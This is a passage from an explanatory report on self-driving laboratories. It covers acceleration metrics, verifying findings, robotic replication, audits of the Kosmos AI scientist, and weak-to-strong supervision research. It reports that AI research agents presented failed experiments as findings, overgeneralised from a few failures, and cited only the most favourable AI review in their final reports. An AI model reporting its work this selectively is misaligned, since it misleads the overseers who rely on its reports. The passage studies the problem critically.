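Researchers use two ratios to compare a closed loop with another way of choosing experiments, called the reference strategy. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the loop needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments to find a yield of 80% and the loop takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. The enhancement factor is the loop's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference strategy's best result after the same number. If the best yield after 10 experiments is 80% for the loop and 50% for random choice, the enhancement factor is 1.6.

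Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, collected published figures for both. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to be larger for problems with more variables. For example, suppose a laboratory wants a recipe from the best 1% of those available. Random choice needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5). A loop six times as efficient would need about 12.

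However, only seven of the 33 acceleration factors in the review come from studies that tested the loop with physical experiments. The rest come from replays of old data or from computer models. Nineteen of the 33 use random choice as the reference, which is a weak baseline because a competent chemist doesn't choose experiments at random. Only one, a factor of 1.3 on a simulated problem with a single variable, compares an optimiser with people.

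The choice of target can also change the factor a great deal. One study compared a Bayesian optimiser with a fixed grid of tests in a search for tough 3D-printed structures. The factor was 18 when the target was the grid's best result, and 56 when the target was the optimiser's own best result within a time limit.

Another entry, 37.5, comes from a search for light-emitting crystals called quantum dots. The researchers first ran 150 experiments spread over the range of possible conditions, and the best dots reached an efficiency of 151% (such dots can emit more than one photon for each one they absorb). The closed loop then reached 158% after four iterations. The factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, but the loop had learned from those 150 experiments, and counting them would remove the apparent acceleration. A fairer test would have continued the spread-out experiments until they also reached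 158%.

The review also describes a more informative contest, in which an optimiser and 50 expert chemists each tried to find the best yield in a large set of recorded reactions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser was ahead on average. It later found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. An optimiser that starts without a chemist's knowledge needs results to learn from, so people may do better when experiments are so slow that a project has time for only a few.

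Enhancement factors vary even more, partly because each problem limits how large they can be. If the best possible yield is 90% and a typical recipe gives 45%, no method can be expected to do more than about twice as well as random choice. Adesiji and colleagues found that the advantage over random choice usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. It then shrinks, because random choice eventually finds good recipes too.

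Neither factor measures time. Suppose random choice needs 60 experiments to reach a result and can run them all in a one-day batch, while the loop needs only 10 but runs them one after another, each taking a day. The loop has an acceleration factor of 6 but finishes nine days later. An article from Argonne National Laboratory, reprinted by AZoM, puts the potential gain from robotic laboratories at tens to hundreds of times. But the article's answer to whether the system already works faster than a human scientist is "Not yet". For now, much of the benefit comes from robots working through the night.

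### Lifetime, precision and other measures

Volk and Abolhasani recommend that laboratories report their degree of autonomy, operating lifetime, throughput, precision, use of materials, the range of conditions their equipment can reach, and the efficiency of their search. They distinguish lifetimes with human help from those without it, and demonstrated lifetimes from expected ones. The reactor with the short-lived ingredient had a demonstrated lifetime of two days without help and up to a month with it.

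A fast laboratory can still produce data too noisy to help the search much. If errors are independent, halving the noise in an average takes four times as many measurements. In the GPT-5 study, changes to the stock solutions cut the typical variation between identical wells from above 40% to 17%. Getting the same improvement from repeats alone would have taken more than five times as many wells, since (40 / 17)² ≈ 5.5.

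Volk and Abolhasani also warn against measuring precision by repeating one experiment several times in a row. In a real search the conditions keep changing, and traces of one run may affect the next. They recommend running a random experiment between repeats to reproduce these effects.

Few laboratories report enough for a buyer or a funder to judge them. Of 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani examined, 65% did not compare their algorithm with any other, and 71% gave no figures for the precision of their equipment. The sample is small and predates recent language-model systems, but it suggests that throughput figures alone can be misleading.

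### Ways to speed up the bench

Flow reactors like the one in PoLARIS save time by measuring liquids as they move through a tube. They use little material, and they don't need a robot to carry vials between instruments. Volk and Abolhasani's reactor could in theory take more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but it took about 100 with the longer reactions they wanted to study. In the work they reviewed, the speed of the reactions usually limited how fast data could be collected.

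Running samples in parallel has a similar limit. According to *Polymer Brushes and Grafted Polymers* (2026), Ada, a laboratory for thin films, works on up to four samples at once and completes about four experiments an hour. Parallel work raises throughput but doesn't make the first result arrive sooner, so the software must either wait for that result or choose the next samples without it.

Another approach is to replace a slow measurement with a quick one. Hur and Lee propose an agent that predicts the result of a slow test from quicker tests, and orders the slow one only when the prediction is too uncertain. For example, a hardness test, which presses on the surface of an alloy, can often predict how much pulling force the alloy will withstand. But it won't reveal hidden pores that could make the metal snap, so the agent would need to recognise when the quick test is unreliable. Hur and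 Lee are still building the laboratory and have no results to report.

An agent that weighs how long each experiment takes must also account for what else is in the queue. In McDannald and colleagues' laboratory, adding a fourth vial to a heating block that already has three may take almost no extra time, while the same recipe at a different temperature could occupy another block for two days. The software that chooses experiments usually treats the time each one takes as independent of the others. The scheduler can account for these interactions, but it took 28 seconds to plan one batch of 16 samples, and there are too many possible batches to plan them all. It also minimises total time without taking into account which samples would be most informative.

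Bai and colleagues are trying to shorten the engineering. Their system uses GPT-6 Astra to build a computer model of a laboratory from photographs and equipment details, practise movements in the model, and then refine them on real robots. For an existing flow-chemistry platform, the system built the computer model, including the 28 channels that carry fluid, in about 90 minutes. It also designed a missing vial holder, 3D-printed it, and installed it with a robot arm.

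In the main demonstration, the system connected a pipetting robot, a plate sealer and a light-measuring instrument to make cadmium sulfide quantum dots under a range of conditions. The plate then spent eight hours at 60 °C while the dots grew, a wait that better engineering could not have avoided. The agent's cycles of reasoning and trial were too slow for the chemistry, so the system turned successful movements into ordinary scripts that run without the language model.

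Other demonstrations took place only in simulation, including a workflow with several robots at separate workstations and one delivering samples between floors of a building. People approved plans, settled disagreements between agents and supplied facts that the sensors couldn't detect, such as how far a needle should go into a vial. Bai and colleagues haven't yet measured how much engineering time the system saves. Their work shows that agents can do some of this engineering, but it doesn't yet show that they remove the bottleneck.

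Cloud laboratories spread the cost of building equipment over many users. *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Carnegie Mellon University with 60,000 square feet of space and more than 80 major instruments. A small research group could use equipment there that it could not afford to buy, and one group could run experiments when another isn't using the equipment.

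Sharing can also create queues. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) treats laboratory time as scarce and proposes a scheduler that divides measurements among competing AI agents in each round. It gives a full quota to agents that seem likely enough to solve their problem and uses the remaining capacity to identify the best agent. This could make good use of a busy laboratory, but an agent with an unusual idea and a poor record might wait a long time to test it.

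### Processes that cannot be hurried

Researchers disagree about how much physical experiments will limit discovery. Hur and Lee describe them as the step that limits how fast AI agents can make discoveries. Huerta and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that sell AI, quantum computing and automated research, expect the main limit in chemistry to shift from generating data to combining different kinds of knowledge.

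One example is a search for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, an ingredient of plastics. Robots tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and scientists edited the machine-learning model directly when it conflicted with their understanding of the chemistry. The search took 5 weeks, compared with an estimated 60 by conventional methods. Nobody ran the conventional search for comparison, and the saving combines faster tests with better choices of what to test, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It does suggest that a laboratory can avoid much bench work when each test is quick and people can use what they know to guide the search.

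Better choices of experiment help much less when one experiment takes years. *Autonomous Hyperspectral Characterisation Station* (2024) describes a robot for studying biodegradable polymers as they break down, which requires measurements through days, nights and weekends over a long period. The robot can take these measurements in place of a person, but it doesn't make the polymers break down faster.

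Adesiji and colleagues list acceleration factors of 2 and 5 for replays of old data on battery life. A factor of 5 would mean testing a fifth as many batteries, which could save a lot of money and laboratory space. But a direct test of a battery's full life still takes as long as the battery lasts under the test conditions.

Trials of medicines are also limited by how long effects take to appear. A trial of ripasudil, the drug that Robin suggested for dry macular degeneration, would have to follow patients for years. A hospital network could enrol a thousand patients at once, which would make the estimate more precise, but it would still have to wait three years to learn how their sight had changed by then. Toxicity can also take years to appear, so a drug that causes harm after five years may look safe in every six-month experiment.

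Researchers can sometimes speed up the process itself. Many chemical reactions go roughly twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming, so a material kept 40 °C hotter than usual might age about 16 times as fast, which would fit four years of ageing into three months. This works only if the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures. For example, a plastic that slowly turns brittle at room temperature may melt in the oven instead.

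Early signs can also stand in for a later outcome, as when a doctor uses blood pressure to estimate the risk of a stroke. A closed loop can then use the early sign to complete many rounds while the slow test continues. But if a drug improves the sign without improving the outcome, the loop will keep refining that drug until the slow results arrive.

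## How can a finding be checked when no reference answer exists?

A finding that is new to science has no reference answer, so people have to check the steps that led to it. Many of those steps can be checked because they have known answers of their own. For example, a chemist can't look up the yield of a reaction that nobody has run, but she can test whether her instrument gives the right reading for a solution of known strength.

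### Five links in a finding

Suppose a self-driving laboratory reports that an additive doubles the yield of a reaction by protecting the catalyst. The claim depends on at least five things being true, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

| Link | How it might fail | Who or what can test it |
|---|---|---|
| The sample was what the system thought | The additive's bottle contained an active impurity | A chemist who analyses the sample by a second method |
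| The instrument worked | The detector drifted during the week | A technician or robot that measures a standard of known strength |
| The software read the signal correctly | It took a by-product's peak for the product's | An analyst with the raw data and different software |
| The effect isn't chance | The laboratory tried 1,000 additives and one got lucky | Repeat runs, and a statistician who knows how many additives the laboratory tried |
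| The explanation is right | The additive works by removing water and does nothing for the catalyst | An experiment for which the two explanations predict different results |

A robot can do much of the checking for the first four links. For example, it can run a standard and a blank with every batch, which adds little work. Explanations are harder to check because no standard sample of a correct explanation exists. Somebody has to think of a rival explanation, which Adam's software could not do for the yeast gene YIL033C.

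If the explanation is wrong, the additive still doubles the yield and a factory could still use it, but if the software misread the signal, the yield may not have risen at all. Even fairly reliable links leave a lot of doubt when a claim needs all of them. If each of the five independently holds nine times out of ten, all five hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

King notes that the physical world, unlike a business rival, doesn't try to deceive the people who study it. Wrong findings therefore come mostly from faults in the laboratory or in the reasoning. King warns that AI scientists could "automate error", since a machine can repeat the same fault thousands of times.

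A team using a robot chemist in Glasgow published a wrong reading and later corrected it. *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning* (Granda, Donina and colleagues, 2018) described a system that learned to predict which chemicals would react with each other. According to the review *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials*, the system learned from about a tenth of roughly 1,000 combinations, predicted reactivity with more than 86% accuracy, and led the team to four new reactions. In June 2019, *Nature* published a correction because the team had misidentified one substance, compound 22. The correction changed the main text and two figures.

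Detecting that a mixture has reacted is a separate task from identifying what it has become. A later version of the robot could detect a reaction without identifying what was in the mixture. The mistake about compound 22 therefore need not affect the predictions of reactivity, but it does affect any claim about that compound. Making the compound again would probably have produced the same measurements and led to the same misreading.

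### Why most first hits can be false

The fourth link, chance, matters more in closed loops because they can test so many candidates. Suppose a laboratory screens 1,000 compounds, of which ten have a real effect. The test flags as hits 90% of the compounds that have a real effect and 5% of those that don't.

| Stage | Real effects still in | False hits still in | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
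| After the first test | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| After one independent repeat | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| After two independent repeats | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |

When only 1 in 100 compounds has an effect, most hits will be false even if the test detects 90% of real effects and correctly rejects 95% of compounds without one. Among 10,000 compounds, the test would flag 90 of the 100 that have an effect and 495 of the 9,900 that don't.

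The calculation is quicker with odds. A compound with a real effect is 18 times as likely to be flagged as one without (0.9 / 0.05 = 18), so each independent hit multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 18. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become 18 to 99 after one hit and 324 to 99 after two.

Repeating only the hits means retesting about 58 compounds, which adds 6% to the cost of the screen. But requiring a second hit also discards some real effects, and by the end of the first repeat the laboratory has lost about two of the original ten.

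The chance that a first hit is real depends as much on the share of candidates that have a real effect as on the test. If only one candidate in 1,000 has a real effect, 1.8% of first hits are real, compared with 82% if one in five does. A system that proposes thousands of unlikely ideas therefore needs more checking for each hit than a system with a good record. This is one reason to measure how often a system's suggestions succeed.

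### When both runs share an error

The rise from 15% to 77% depends on false hits occurring by chance, so that the same compound is unlikely to produce two. Suppose instead that some compounds glow faintly and the analysis software wrongly counts the glow as a real effect. About 40 of the 50 false hits are glowing compounds, and the other ten are due to chance.

The laboratory now makes fresh samples, runs all the hits again and analyses the results with the same software. Nearly all the compounds that passed by chance drop out, but the 40 glowing ones pass again, along with about eight that have a real effect. So only 17% of the compounds that passed twice have a real effect, less than two percentage points more than after the first run.

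A person could do far better by reanalysing the first run's raw data with a different program, without using a robot. This might expose most of the glowing compounds, because the error is in how the data were interpreted rather than in the measurement. The A-Lab team similarly reanalysed its X-ray patterns by hand and cast doubt on four claimed products without any new synthesis.

The most useful check depends on which part of the experiment is least reliable. New samples from a different supplier can reveal contamination, but not faulty software. A repeat in another laboratory changes many things at once, so agreement between the two laboratories is strong evidence for the finding. Disagreement is harder to interpret because any of the changes could have caused it.

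### A robot that retested published claims

Robots can also check what people have published. Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, used Eve, the robot scientist that King's group built for drug screening. Text-mining software searched 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted 35,925 statements, each about a drug that changes a gene's activity. The researchers chose 74 of these that were of medical interest.

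Eve treated two kinds of breast cancer cell with each drug, and the researchers measured how much RNA the cells made from the gene. Two teams did the work months apart in the same laboratory, using slightly different protocols. The hypotheses came from the literature and the results did not change them, so Eve did not run as a closed loop.

In 43 of the 74 cases, at least one team found a statistically significant change in at least one kind of cell. This count includes changes in either direction, so it shows that Eve could get a consistent result, not that the paper was right. In 22 cases, the change agreed with the published claim:

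| Cells used in the original paper | Confirmed claims |
|---|---|
| The same kind as in Eve's confirming test | 6 |
| One of Eve's two kinds, but Eve confirmed the claim in the other | 4 |
| Neither of Eve's two kinds | 12 |

In about a dozen cases, Eve's result was the opposite of the paper's. For example, one paper reported that resveratrol, a plant compound, increases the activity of the tumour-suppressing gene PTEN, but Eve's experiments showed a decrease in both kinds of cell. Eve's results agreed with the published direction in 22 cases, so the published direction predicted them only somewhat better than chance.

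Some of the 22 may also be due to chance. If both teams tested every claim in both kinds of cell, each claim had four chances to reach significance. For a drug with no effect, four tests with a 5% false-alarm rate give at least one false alarm 19% of the time. That would be up to 14 of the 74 claims, about half of them in the published direction. The best-supported claim doesn't have this problem, because both teams found in both kinds of cell that the cancer drug SAHA reduces the activity of CCND1, a gene that helps control cell division.

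The University of Cambridge announced that the study had found less than one third of the results to be reproducible. The study confirmed 22 of 74 claims (30%), but the others were not necessarily false. Roper and colleagues list several ways in which a true claim could fail their test. Cells of the same named type change over time and differ between laboratories. The original experiment may have used a different protocol, and a change in a protein may not show up as a change in RNA. Their own measurement could also have been wrong. Eve used one dose and one treatment time for every drug, so it would have missed an effect that needs a higher dose.

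The study is the closest thing to a large test of replication by robot, but both teams used the same machine in the same building, so a fault in either could have affected both teams' results. Published cases of one self-driving laboratory repeating another's finding are hard to find. The five laboratories that searched for laser materials divided the work to find them faster, not to check each other's results.

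A direct test would be fairly simple to design. One laboratory could send another its ten best recipes mixed with ten mediocre ones, all unlabeled, and see whether the second laboratory ranks them in the same order. The two laboratories should use different analysis software, or the test would be open to the kind of shared flaw described above.

Roper and colleagues estimate that testing all of the nearly 36,000 statements would take five years and cost about $10 million, or $278 each. They contrast this with an earlier project that repeated cancer experiments by hand and cost $52,574 per completed paper. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the manual project repeated a paper's main results and corresponded with its authors, while Eve tested single sentences with one standard method. Eve also took about 18 months to test 74 statements, so the plan requires a more than hundredfold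 increase in speed, from about four statements a month to nearly 600. Roper and colleagues call this straightforward engineering, which seems optimistic.

### Checking an AI scientist statement by statement

Other findings come from analysing existing data, and a scientist can check these by redoing the analysis. Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours writing code and reading papers before producing its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three of these reports.

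The scientists could not see the code or papers Kosmos had relied on, which made it harder for them to copy its mistakes. They counted a statement as supported if their own analysis or literature search led to the same conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues give the results as percentages, and the counts below are whole numbers that fit those percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share |
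|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos did worst at interpreting results. Mitchener and colleagues think this is because Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 19 interpretive statements, the true accuracy rate for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%.

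Kosmos's claims are 79% accurate on average, and each discovery it describes contains about 25 of them, so a reader should expect about five to be wrong. Some errors will be harmless, but an error in a claim that the conclusion depends on could undo it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and important, so experts have to spend time on each report.

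The audit mainly tests the later links. A scientist who reanalyses the same dataset can find a coding mistake but not a mislabelled sample. In one test, Kosmos analysed measurements from the brains of cooled mice without seeing the original team's conclusions. For the 15 substances that changed most, its estimates almost exactly matched the team's (R² = 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit). This is excellent evidence that Kosmos handled the numbers correctly, but it is not evidence that the mouse samples were sound, because both analyses started from the same measurements.

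Mitchener and colleagues also checked some of Kosmos's discoveries with one of Edison's own agents, the data-analysis agent that Kosmos itself uses. One discovery concerned flippases, proteins that keep a certain fat on the inner side of a cell's membrane. When the fat reaches the outer side, it signals immune cells to consume the cell. Kosmos found that flippase genes become less active with age in brain cells vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease, and proposed that immune cells then remove these cells. The researchers gave the agent the claim and the original data and had it test the claim five times, and all five runs supported the claim.

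Those five runs provide much less evidence than five independent analysts would, because they used the same data and the same agent, and the prompt told the agent what it was expected to find. Five more runs on mouse data from another research group are more informative, because the animals and measurements were different. They also supported the claim, though the changes were smaller. Neither dataset includes measurements of where the fat was or whether immune cells had removed any neurons, so the fifth link, the explanation, still needs to be tested by experiment.

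In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), an outside group, tested three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation and cancer by comparing each with the results of random genes on the same data. For example, if the hypothesis is that a set of genes predicts patient outcomes, testing thousands of random sets of the same size shows how well a set can predict them by chance.

| Hypothesis | Random genes or sets that did at least as well | Verdict of Nusrat and Nusrat |
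|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict a cell's response to radiation | 75.6% | False |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how strongly a group of genes switches on after radiation | 0.39% | Well supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 1.7% on one measure, 37% on another | Uncertain |

According to the second hypothesis, another gene, OGT, also predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a different group of genes, but 34% of random genes predicted this as well as OGT did.

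The comparison with random genes is a good idea, but two of the verdicts are too confident. The test of DNA-repair genes used only four kinds of cell. Four items have 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance 2 times in 24, or 8%. No result could have met the usual 5% standard, so it would be fairer to call this hypothesis unsupported than false.

The verdict on CDO1 has the opposite problem. If the dataset covers 20,000 genes, 0.39% of them is 78 genes that predict the response as well as CDO1 does. Nusrat and Nusrat also acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's datasets. Kosmos may have chosen CDO1 because it stood out in that data, so finding that it stands out there again adds little evidence. Measuring CDO1 in new cells would be a much stronger test.

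### Asking the people who know the question

Some research can't be checked by marking each statement right or wrong, because a study may contain no false statement and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to judge the results. The agents could not find the answers online, and the judges had spent months on the same questions.

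Both questions were about AI. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each for six days, with $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

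The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. In the study of tables, the agent tried several signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who judged that paper, called this "a huge leap". A repeat of that study with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar weaknesses.

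These judges could catch an error that checking each statement separately might miss. The agent may have reported each failed signal accurately, but it was wrong to generalise from a few failures to all possible signals. The judges could also compare the agent's work with approaches they had tried themselves.

The study covers only two cases, both computational. Agents could rerun an experiment within hours and didn't have to deal with spoiled reagents or broken robot arms, so the results don't show how they would do in a physical laboratory. The judges knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. They were also co-authors of the evaluation, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its leaders were known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The scores were low enough that these biases probably didn't change the verdict, but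 similar biases would matter much more for a paper of middling quality.

Such judges are also unavailable for the questions where people most need them, because a shadow evaluation, like the test of Google's co-scientist on phage tails, requires somebody to have already worked out an answer.

### AI models as reviewers

This study also provides useful evidence about a cheaper kind of check, because its agents had AI reviewers. One was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. The agents could also use three outside reviewing tools, two of them free and the third worth $60 a review. They could revise the paper and request another review many times within six days, more often than a human referee would accept.

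The separate reviewer never recommended acceptance in either study. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the agent had picked its own examples and that a few failed signals don't rule out others. In the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol, the reviewer was another copy of the same model and also rejected the drafts, so a model can find faults in the work of a model like itself.

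The AI reviewers were less good at ranking the faults. They listed serious objections among many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers were also too lenient, usually choosing "weak reject" for papers that the human judges rejected outright. One of the outside tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. Citing only the most favourable of several reviews is selective reporting, like running many tests and reporting only the positive results.

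Kirgis and colleagues can't say how accurate the reviewers were, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Measuring accuracy requires a mixture of sound and faulty papers, ideally including some with planted errors. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard for this, since two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of them.

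The study also doesn't measure how often a reviewer and the agent it reviews make the same mistake. There is reason to expect some overlap, because two models trained on similar text may both repeat a false claim that appears often in that text, or both accept the same wrong explanation. If an agent is wrong about 10% of its claims and an independent reviewer misses a tenth of those errors, 1% of the claims are wrong and undetected. If the reviewer instead makes the same mistake as the agent on half of the wrong claims, and so misses them, the figure is at least 5%. Adding more copies of the same reviewer would barely reduce that figure.

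A reviewer that reads only the paper can't check the first two links, because a paper based on a contaminated sample may look exactly like one based on a clean sample. AI reviewers seem most useful for finding problems visible in the text, code or raw data, such as a missing control or a wrong unit. Their objections are worth following up, but their approval is weaker evidence, at least until someone has measured how often they approve faulty work.

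### What a laboratory should release

Outsiders can check a link only if they have the material it depends on. With raw data, they can test how the software interpreted the signal. The A-Lab's critics had to reconstruct its measurements from published graphs, which made their conclusions less certain. A laboratory should release the instrument's original files, along with the standards and blanks it ran in the same batch, so that others can check the instrument as well as the analysis.

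Readers need to see the failed runs to judge how many of the positive results could be due to chance. In the screening example, a reader who saw only the 58 hits could not work out that most were false, because the calculation depends on the 1,000 compounds tested. The team should therefore release a record of every attempt, marking each failed run as either a negative result or an experiment the machine failed to carry out. They should also list any analyses they tried and dropped.

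Protocols have to be complete enough for a stranger to follow. Roper and colleagues note that many published protocols are not complete enough even for a human reader. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the obstacles met by a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. Robotic laboratories have an advantage because their machines already need exact instructions, which a laboratory can share like computer code. But these instructions leave out whatever people did by hand, such as preparing solutions or filtering out solid particles, so staff need to write those steps down separately.

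The code should include the analysis software, the program that chose the experiments and, for a language model, the exact version, the prompts and the record of its actions. Kosmos links each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it, so a checker doesn't have to guess how it reached a conclusion. Rerunning the whole system is a poor substitute for these records, because separate Kosmos runs on the same question may lead to different discoveries. Some material may have to be released later, as when Kirgis and colleagues held back the detailed logs for one of their two studies because the original paper was not yet public.

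Publishing a precise claim also helps. Li recommends that every result come with the stronger claim that the evidence does not yet support. A laboratory might write that the additive doubled the yield in this reactor with this catalyst, but that nobody has tested whether it protects the catalyst. Someone outside the laboratory would then know which experiment to run next.

Samples are the hardest thing to share, but they are the only way to recheck the first link directly. A laboratory can keep a little of each important powder and send some to anyone who wants to measure it with a different instrument. Living cells are harder to share because they keep changing after the experiment. Freezing some on the day of the test would at least give anyone checking later cells close to the ones the robot used.

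## Can people oversee a system that learns from experiments they have not done?

Raw data, failed runs and spare samples help outsiders check a finding. The people who train an AI scientist have a harder task, because they must tell it which answers and actions are good when it may have learned things from its experiments that they don't know. Researchers use the term "weak supervisor" for a person or model that trains or judges a more capable system.

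### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do, which they called the ceiling.

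Their measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that copied the supervisor, mistakes included, would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0. A student that scored 75% would have a PGR of 15 / 30, or 0.5.

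On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that favoured confident predictions. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, recovering only about 30 to 40% of the gap even with two improvements, one of which relied on the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: a poor supervisor limits the student, and too much training on the supervisor's labels teaches the student the supervisor's errors.

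Burns and colleagues think a model can outperform its supervisor because the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". In one experiment that supports this, they used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The probe's accuracy averaged 72% on the original large model and 78% after the model had trained on the supervisor's flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's internal activity, which would be odd if the model had only learned to copy its supervisor.

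This explanation is hard to apply to laboratory knowledge. If nobody has tested an additive, its effect is in neither the training text nor the supervisor's labels, so there is nothing to elicit. A system that has run the experiment may know the answer, but Burns and colleagues suspect that knowledge gained through reinforcement learning is harder to elicit than knowledge seen in text. They add that their results may be too optimistic, because many of their test questions probably appeared in the training text in some form.

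One experiment avoided this problem. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labelled pictures to train a model that had previously learned only from unlabelled images. That model then did considerably better than AlexNet. However, AlexNet already had the right categories. A supervisor who has never considered that a kinase might explain slow yeast growth can't label examples of that explanation, even inaccurately.

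The PGR also requires correct answers, which nobody has yet for a finding that is new to science. A laboratory could supply them afterwards. For example, a small model trained on published reactions could label 500 untried ones, a larger model could learn from those labels, and robots could then run the reactions to score both models.

In many self-driving laboratories, people can open the database of results, so supervisors may not need the system to tell them the new fact. They need it to say honestly whether its report matches those results. Ordinary text does contain examples of comparing claims with data, so weak supervision seems more promising for that skill than for the chemistry.

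### Old skills and new facts

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the idea that weak supervision draws on what a model has already learned. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on hundreds of copies of two language models, saved at successive points in their initial training on text. Of the 154 copies of one model, Pythia-6.9B, about the first 15 failed to beat a weaker supervisor. Later copies succeeded, and then the gains levelled off. The test trained only a simple final layer and kept the rest of each model fixed, so it could hardly have shown a model learning something unfamiliar.

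Awano and Suzuki (2026) give a mathematical version in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student starts with information that narrows the possibilities to a small region containing the right feature, and they prove that a weak teacher's labels are then enough to find that feature. Their result doesn't cover a student that starts without this information. However, not every mathematical model requires initial training, since *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a student that starts from random settings.

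Researchers disagree more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of a model's answer can make it perform nearly as well as a version trained with rewards. This suggests that reward training often brings out reasoning the model could already do. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the effect of rewards depends on the model's starting point. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, rewards make that solution more common. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, rewards may teach the combination. If it lacks the skills, it probably needs other training first.

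Qu tested this on three small models with artificial tasks. Some models could carry out every component reliably but still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution for the reward to reinforce. A modest number of worked examples fixed this. In a laboratory where one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and robots run 200 experiments a day, roughly the average rate in the GPT-5 protein study, the first success would take about 500 days on average. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of rewarded attempts needed to improve much on the starting model grows exponentially.

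*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the training method doesn't determine whether a model gains new abilities, since learning from examples can add them and learning from rewards can merely amplify old ones. It can also be hard to tell which has happened, because a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical test scores, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) observe in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

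One proposal is to count the bits of useful information that a model absorbs in training. Before each update, the model predicts the next label. The lower the probability it gave the correct label, the more bits are needed to encode that label. The measure is the total number of bits minus the number the finished model would need for the same number of labels. Suppose a model starts by guessing at yes-or-no questions, which takes 1 bit per answer, and ends up certain and correct, which takes none. If the change comes after 20 questions, the model has absorbed about 20 bits and may well have had the ability already. If it comes after 600, the model has absorbed about 600 bits, which looks more like learning from scratch.

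A fact can be new even if it carries few bits, though. Learning whether an additive works gives at most one bit to a chemist who starts at even odds, but the answer may be new to everyone. Most of this debate is about skills, and a system can discover new facts with skills it already has, as Adam did with fixed rules of inference. A model's supervisors could fall behind on the facts even if rewards never taught it a new way to reason.

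### Can nature do the supervising?

One response is that the system doesn't need a knowledgeable supervisor, because experimental results can correct it, and those results don't depend on who is watching or what anyone believes. A system rewarded for good readings could therefore keep improving after its trainers can no longer judge its work. Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards relies on this idea, and PoLARIS fits it well, since nobody had to know the brightest recipe in advance for the software to find one.

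The argument needs at least three premises: the reading doesn't depend on the supervisor's opinions, a better reading means a better result, and people need to know only whether the result is better. The first premise is sound unless the instrument or its set-up is faulty.

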